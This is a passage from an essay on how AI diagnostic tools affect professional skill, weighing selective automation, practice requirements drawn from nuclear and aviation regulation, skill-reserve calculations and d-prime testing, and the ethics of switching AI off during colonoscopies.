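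Making a good tool worse is much harder to defend. A hospital could argue that every patient faces a lower risk if an inferior tool keeps the radiologist alert, and that patients would agree to this before anyone knew whose scan the tool would misread. This would be a good argument if the hospital had strong evidence that errors fell overall, but the experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers don't provide that evidence.

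The patient whose bleed the degraded tool missed would have a strong complaint, because the hospital already had a tool that would have found it. He could also point out that the hospital could have let the radiologist read the scan first and then run the better tool. That would have made her judge the scan herself without denying him the tool's accuracy. (She might still take less care if she expected the tool to catch her mistakes, but the hospital would have a record of her first readings.) The hospital could justify using the weaker tool only if that alternative had failed and there was good evidence that the weaker tool reduced harm. Patients should also know about the policy. Telling staff that a tool is less accurate than it is would be a lie, even if it made them more careful.

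### Letting the AI decide alone

These measures all try to keep an expert involved in every case, but sometimes her involvement isn't worth keeping. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, argue that people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, or too unsure of themselves to overrule it. They conclude that such systems should generally not be used for high-stakes decisions unless they are significantly better than people at the task, or at a distinct part of it. Complacency is most dangerous when a system is good enough to cause it but still makes mistakes people could catch. When a system is far better than people, human control adds little or nothing, and their effort is better spent on the parts of the work they do well.

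Under selective automation, which Agarwal and colleagues tested on fact-checkers, the AI decides alone only in cases where it is reliably confident. The argument for it is strongest when experts are short of time.

Suppose a department reads 1,000 scans a week with an AI tool. The tool's confidence is high for 800 of them, and it gets 0.1 percent of those wrong. Its confidence is low for the other 200, and it gets 10 percent of those wrong, so it makes about 21 errors. The radiologists have 1,000 minutes to check the scans. If they spend one minute on every scan and catch 40 percent of the errors, 12 or 13 remain. If they spend five minutes on each of the 200 low-confidence scans and catch 90 percent of the errors there, about three remain, including about one in the 800 scans they don't open.

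They also have more reason to make the effort, because at a 10 percent error rate even the self-interested radiologist checks without a bonus. The work may also be more satisfying. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants felt better about making sure borderline answers got a fair grade than about checking everything.

Selective automation is also more honest, because the emergency doctor receives a report stating that software alone read the scan, rather than one signed by someone who didn't look at it. American hospitals could do this only if the rules no longer required a physician's approval.

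#### When the AI is confident and wrong

This argument depends heavily on the 0.1 percent error rate, which the AI's stated confidence doesn't establish. A tool that reports 99.9 percent certainty may be wrong far more often than one time in a thousand. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the hospital would need to audit about 3,000 confident readings without finding an error. It should do this separately for groups such as children and patients with metal implants.

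The tool's error rate on confident readings can also change. If a new scanner raised it from 0.1 to 2 percent, the department would send out about 16 wrong reports a week instead of one, and nobody would be checking them. To guard against this, the department could send a random 5 percent of the confident cases, or 40 a week, to radiologists who read them without seeing the tool's answer. Even if the radiologists made no mistakes, they would have only a 55 percent chance of finding an error in the first week. The chance would reach 98 percent after five weeks, but by then nearly 80 wrong reports would have gone out. Sampling 20 percent would raise the first-week chance to 96 percent but require four times as many readings. For a condition as dangerous as a bleed, the extra readings are probably worthwhile, at least after any change to the scanners or the software.

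The sample also gives the radiologists some ordinary scans to read. Otherwise they would see only the doubtful ones, and Bainbridge's warning about taking away the easy parts of a job would apply. Forty ordinary scans a week, divided among a whole department, may be enough to detect a change in the tool but too few to keep everyone in practice.

#### When people want a human decision

People may want a person to decide even when the AI is accurate. If Susienka is right that this applies to decisions such as life imprisonment, a tool's confidence is no reason to automate them.

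For many other decisions, an organisation can limit automation to the outcome that people have no reason to contest. A benefits agency could let its software approve claims that are very likely to be valid, so that those claimants are paid quickly, and send any claim that might be refused to a caseworker. The agency would pay some claims it should have refused, but it can estimate that cost and decide whether to accept it. Cigna's software did roughly the opposite by picking out claims to refuse.

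This approach doesn't transfer easily to medicine. Patients hope for a clear scan, but a scan with a missed bleed would also be reported as clear. Errors in these reports do the most harm, so a hospital would need far stronger evidence of accuracy to automate them than the benefits agency needs for its decisions.

Some patients will still want a doctor to read their scans. The hospital can tell them how often the software and the radiologists each misread scans like theirs, and let them choose. It can easily do this if few patients ask for a doctor, but if most did, its radiologists would be back to spending about a minute on each scan.

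## How to preserve professional skill over the years

If a department lets its AI tool read the easy scans alone, its radiologists may see too few ordinary scans to stay in practice. Nuclear plants and airlines had a similar problem long before hospitals did. Their regulators responded with practice requirements, which let professionals keep the right to perform a task only if they have performed it recently.

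### Practice requirements in nuclear power and aviation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* subpart requires operators of US power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, roughly a ninth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under a qualified colleague's direction before resuming the role, including a full plant tour and shift handovers.

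A reactor operator can spend much of a shift watching automatic systems work, so hours on shift alone don't show that he could take over from them. The regulations therefore also require a yearly operating test and a training programme that restarts at least every two years. Operators practise starting up and shutting down the reactor. They also rehearse failures, such as a loss of coolant or a fault in an automatic control system, and can do so on a simulator that closely reproduces their plant.

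These rules were in force in August 2026 but may change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising its regulations on operators' licences. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC's Usual Nuclear License Updates, No Drama*, the public can comment on the proposal until 9 November 2026.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section, US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, all of which may be in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and can require further manoeuvres first. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA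 pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, who usually do it in a simulator.

A practice requirement protects only the skills it makes people use. Making three landings a quarter gives pilots practice in handling the aircraft, but not in navigating without the flight computer. The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had much more trouble with this kind of navigation than with handling the aircraft.

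### Encouraging practice without measuring it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to preserve manual flying skills through advice. In January 2013, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, it issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, but it set no minimum amount of hand flying.

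Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not found out whether airlines had increased manual flying since the alert. Some airlines may have kept their own figures, but the regulator could not tell whether its advice had worked. The report also cited a 2010 study in which pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on the manoeuvres tested, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standards.

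By then the FAA had also written a binding rule, which airlines had to follow from 2019. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* section on "extended envelope training", pilots must practise several kinds of manual flying in a simulator every 24 months. One exercise is flying without reliable airspeed readings, the fault that preceded the Air France crash and that most of the pilots in Casner's experiment failed to handle. An inspector can easily check whether a pilot has completed this training, but completing it doesn't show how often he flies by hand on ordinary flights.

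European airlines have no common policy on manual flying. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), some require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practising with passengers on board. It recommends, but does not require, that airlines choose suitable occasions based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience, and then monitor flight data for any loss of precision.

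### Adapting the rules to work with AI

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adapt the rules for reactor operators by requiring a minimum amount of checking without AI, regular tests without it, and a supervised return to work for anyone who falls below the minimum. A hospital could not simply require a minimum number of shifts, because a radiologist who signs AI drafts all day would easily meet that requirement. It would have to count the scans she reads before seeing the tool's output.

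Other professions could also schedule work without AI. A lawyer who reviews contracts with an AI tool might mark up every tenth contract before reading the tool's comments. A caseworker might spend one day a week interviewing claimants and drafting decisions before seeing any AI recommendations. Both would then compare their answers with the AI's, which would also reveal disagreements to investigate.

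It isn't clear how much practice without AI experts need to keep their skills. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection without AI fell even though endoscopists still did nearly half of their procedures without it. If they had lost skill rather than just searched less carefully, even frequent practice did not prevent the loss. A rule that experts do 10 percent of their work without AI is therefore a guess, and a hospital that adopts such a rule should test whether it works.

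Simulation suits some tasks better than others. Radiologists can practise on old scans that look exactly like new ones. Endoscopists can practise spotting growths on recorded video, but not steering the camera to expose every fold. Caseworkers can decide old claims from the file, but they can't ask the claimant follow-up questions, and people must first agree on the right decision. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. They warn that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

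A practice requirement should end when people no longer need the skill. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes a new rule for nuclear plants. Some plants whose core safety functions don't rely on people can operate under a general licence framework, with less need to license operators for each site. A hospital could similarly stop requiring staff to practise a task once it had good evidence that patients would be safe even if no one could do it.

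#### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Dinerstein (2025), in *AI's Potential to Help, Hinder, or Hollow Out Human Expertise*, asks whether health systems will require clinicians to practise without AI, much as the FAA encourages pilots to fly manually. He worries most about moderately experienced clinicians, who could lose confidence in their own decisions. He thinks long practice protects the most senior clinicians, but the fall in detection among the highly experienced Polish endoscopists is evidence against this.

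In October 2026, a partner at KPMG India proposed in Business Today that employers rebuild apprenticeships. Juniors would spend periods doing work by hand, review cases alongside the AI, and practise on cases with deliberately planted errors. He also suggested using experienced professionals whose jobs AI is changing as the first reviewers, which would keep their knowledge in the organisation. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither reports a trial of these measures.

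Gan and Gan haven't tested their scheme either, but they describe how an employer could. The employer would give a checking tool to its teams in random order and test everyone without the tool, both before and after they received it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training. If skills declined in teams that had only the tool but not in teams that also had the training, the employer would know that the tool had weakened skills and that the training could prevent it.

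#### Training juniors

A practice requirement is meant for people who have already learned the skill. Trainees need to learn it first, so a hospital might have them read ordinary scans without the tool until they passed an unaided test. The tool could still help by showing its reading after each trainee had recorded their own, provided that a senior radiologist explained the cases where the two readings differed. Trainees would then get more feedback than they did before AI, and patients would still benefit from both readings.

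This makes juniors slower just when AI can do their routine work cheaply. A law firm that once billed clients for a junior's document review may now have to count those hours as training. Business Today points out that employers often automate this junior work first, though they will later need experienced people to oversee the AI.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Training that starts after an AI fails takes time to help. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation must have at the start to manage until the training takes effect.

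Suppose a hospital needs one unit of skill whenever its AI is unavailable. Staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and training begun when the AI fails first helps four periods later. The hospital must cover the decision at the moment of failure and the next three. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it has 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 unit left at the fourth decision, it must start with

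1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to help, the starting stock of skill must be the requirement divided by q^(L − 1). With an eight-period wait, the hospital would need to start with 2.09 units. If staff lost 20 percent of their skill each period, it would need 1.95 units for a four-period wait.

The table shows the extra skill as errors caught, which are easier to picture. It applies Gan and Gan's detection formula to a hospital that wants staff to catch 90 percent of errors without the AI while wrongly objecting to 5 percent of correct work.

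| Periods since the AI failed | Skill, starting at 1 | Errors caught | Skill, starting at 1.372 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 90% | 1.372 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.900 | 87% | 1.235 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 84% | 1.111 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 81% | 1.000 | 90% |

A hospital whose staff only just meet the standard when the AI fails will therefore fall below it soon afterwards. The loss rate and the wait are invented, and the real figures could be much smaller or larger. The hospital also needs a smaller reserve if trainees are about to qualify, or if working without the AI keeps staff in practice. This practice could matter a great deal, because a radiologist whose tool has broken down reads every scan herself.

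During an interruption, an organisation can also postpone decisions that can wait, or accept more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff who catch 50 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate catch 79 percent when the rate is 20 percent. A benefits agency could refer more doubtful cases to a supervisor for a few weeks. An emergency department can accept fewer extra false alarms, because each one may send a healthy patient for treatment.

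Keeping a reserve of skill can cost money, and better AI can raise that cost. Gan and Gan estimate that guaranteeing 50 percent detection during any interruption would add nothing to costs with their two weaker checkers, because staff would already have enough skill. With the strongest checker, it would add about 15 percent to the organisation's total costs, including the harm from errors. The organisation might still want the guarantee, for example because it can't estimate how often the AI will fail.

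### Testing whether experts are ready

A hospital has to test its staff without the AI to know whether it has enough skill in reserve. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with a bleed and 100 without. She finds 80 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10 healthy scans. A year later she finds 90 bleeds but also flags 20 healthy scans, so the increase in bleeds found doesn't by itself show that her skill has improved.

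Gan and Gan propose a standard measure, d′ ("d-prime"), that separates skill from willingness to raise an alarm. It converts the share of bleeds found and the share of healthy scans flagged into positions on the bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Her score is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 in the first year and 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 in the second, so she has become more willing to flag scans but no better at telling bleeds from healthy scans. If she had found 80 bleeds and flagged 20 healthy scans, her score would have fallen to 1.68.

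Even that fall could be due to chance. With 100 scans of each kind, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 in their example, so one person's score can easily be half a point too high or too low. If ten radiologists' scores fell by 0.44 on average, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A department can therefore learn whether its staff as a group are losing skill well before it can fairly judge any one of them. A simple way to improve the test is to add healthy scans, since using 400 instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

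The test should use the kinds of cases people would face if the AI failed. For example, an AI tool may fail because the hospital has bought a new scanner, and radiologists who do well on images from the old scanner may struggle with images from the new one too. The hospital should also time the test, since a correct reading can arrive too late to help.

Testing the AI alone on the same scans, and then the radiologists with its help, allows two more checks. In Gan and Gan's model, the square of the radiologists' d′ score with help should equal the square of their score without help plus the square of the AI's score. If it is lower, the radiologists and the AI may be missing the same bleeds, or the radiologists may be deferring to the AI too much. A tool that gives only a yes or no can also lower the score. If the AI's own score falls between tests, it may have been failing unnoticed.

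Over several years, results from such tests would replace the invented numbers in the reserve calculation. Comparing scores with records of each person's practice would show how quickly skill fades and how much of it practice restores. The time trainees take to become competent would give a cautious estimate of the wait.

### The cost of practising on real patients

Suppose a hospital performs 2,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 10 percent of them, or 200. If the AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find a growth by 6 percentage points, doctors will find growths in 12 fewer patients a year (200 × 0.06). Many such growths never become cancer, but the hospital can't know which ones will.

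Preparing for breakdowns may not be enough to justify this practice. If it keeps unaided detection 6 percentage points higher and the AI is unavailable for 40 procedures a year, it helps only two or three patients a year. The better argument is that during the other 1,800 procedures, an endoscopist in good practice may notice growths that the AI misses. An improvement of two-thirds of a percentage point there would help 12 patients. The hospital would be hoping for only a small improvement, but it would need evidence of it before asking patients to accept the drawbacks of practice.

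#### Whether consent is enough

The hospital could tell patients about the practice sessions and let them refuse. This would avoid deceiving anyone, and some patients would probably agree for the sake of future ones, as people do when they volunteer for medical research. But a patient gains little from having the AI switched off during their own examination, and the hospital shouldn't suggest that they benefit more.

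Consent can also distribute the risk unfairly. If confident, well-informed patients refuse while others sign whatever the nurse hands them, most of the missed growths will be in people who find it hard to say no. It would help to ask patients well before the day of the procedure, and to choose the sessions by date, as the Polish centres did, so that staff couldn't steer particular patients into them. Even when patients consent, the hospital should still reduce any risk it easily can.

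#### Second readings and simulation

For scans, most of the problem goes away if the radiologist sees the tool's output only after recording her own reading. Colonoscopy is harder because the doctor has to find a growth while the camera is still inside the patient. If the hospital ran the AI on the recording the next day, a patient with a missed growth would have to come back for another procedure.

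The software could instead analyse the video during the examination but hide its marks until the endoscopist had searched each stretch of bowel. She would then go back to anything it had flagged that she had missed. If this caught three-quarters of the missed growths, 3 patients a year would have a growth missed instead of 12. The software couldn't flag a growth in a fold that the camera never showed, and she might search less carefully because she knew a second look was coming. The hospital could check whether she was searching less carefully by comparing her first searches with her results on recorded video.

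Simulation puts no patient at risk, so hospitals should use it for as much practice as they can. The reactor and aviation rules offer a precedent, since operators and pilots rehearse dangerous failures on simulators. Reactor operators must also work real shifts, and EASA wants airlines to include manual flying on ordinary flights when feasible. An endoscopist could likewise practise recognition on video and use real procedures to practise only what video can't teach. If tests showed that video practice kept her detection skill steady, the hospital would have no reason to switch the AI off during real procedures.

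#### The teaching-hospital precedent

Hospitals already let trainees treat patients whom a senior doctor might treat better. The usual defence is that there is no other way to train doctors, and that every patient has benefited from earlier patients who accepted treatment from trainees. If future patients will need endoscopists who can work without AI, the same defence applies to sessions in which endoscopists practise without it.

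But the defence depends on supervision. A senior doctor watches the trainee and takes over when something goes wrong, which keeps the patient's extra risk small. An endoscopist working with the AI off is more like a trainee left alone. Running the AI in the background would restore the supervision. The precedent therefore supports practising on real patients with the AI as a backup, but gives much less support to switching it off.

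A hospital could also switch the AI off only for lower-risk patients. EASA advises considering weather and traffic before flying by hand, and a hospital could similarly keep the AI on for patients with a family history of bowel cancer. If the AI raised detection by only 3 percentage points among the remaining patients, switching it off entirely for 200 of them would leave 6 with undetected growths instead of 12. The endoscopist would get less practice with difficult cases, but she could make up for that on a simulator.

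### Who should pay

If going back over flagged stretches takes an extra five minutes, doing so in 200 procedures a year takes about 17 hours. In the example, this would find growths in 9 patients who would otherwise go home with them. A hospital that switched the AI off completely to save that time would be harming patients to avoid an expense it could afford.

The reactor and airline rules make employers organise the training, through a requalification programme at the plant and an approved training programme at the airline. This arrangement makes sense for AI too, because the employer usually gains from the faster work and decides how much time staff have. Professionals shouldn't earn less because they take time to practise. An endoscopist who is paid per procedure loses money whenever a practice session slows her down, and will look for reasons to cancel it.

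Since trained staff move between hospitals, a regulator could require the same minimum practice at all of them. Small hospitals may be unable to build their own test collections, but a health service or professional body could maintain a shared one and charge each hospital according to its AI use. Developers could build an answer-first mode into their tools. Regulators or large buyers could make that a condition of sale, and hospitals would then pay for it in the price of the tool.
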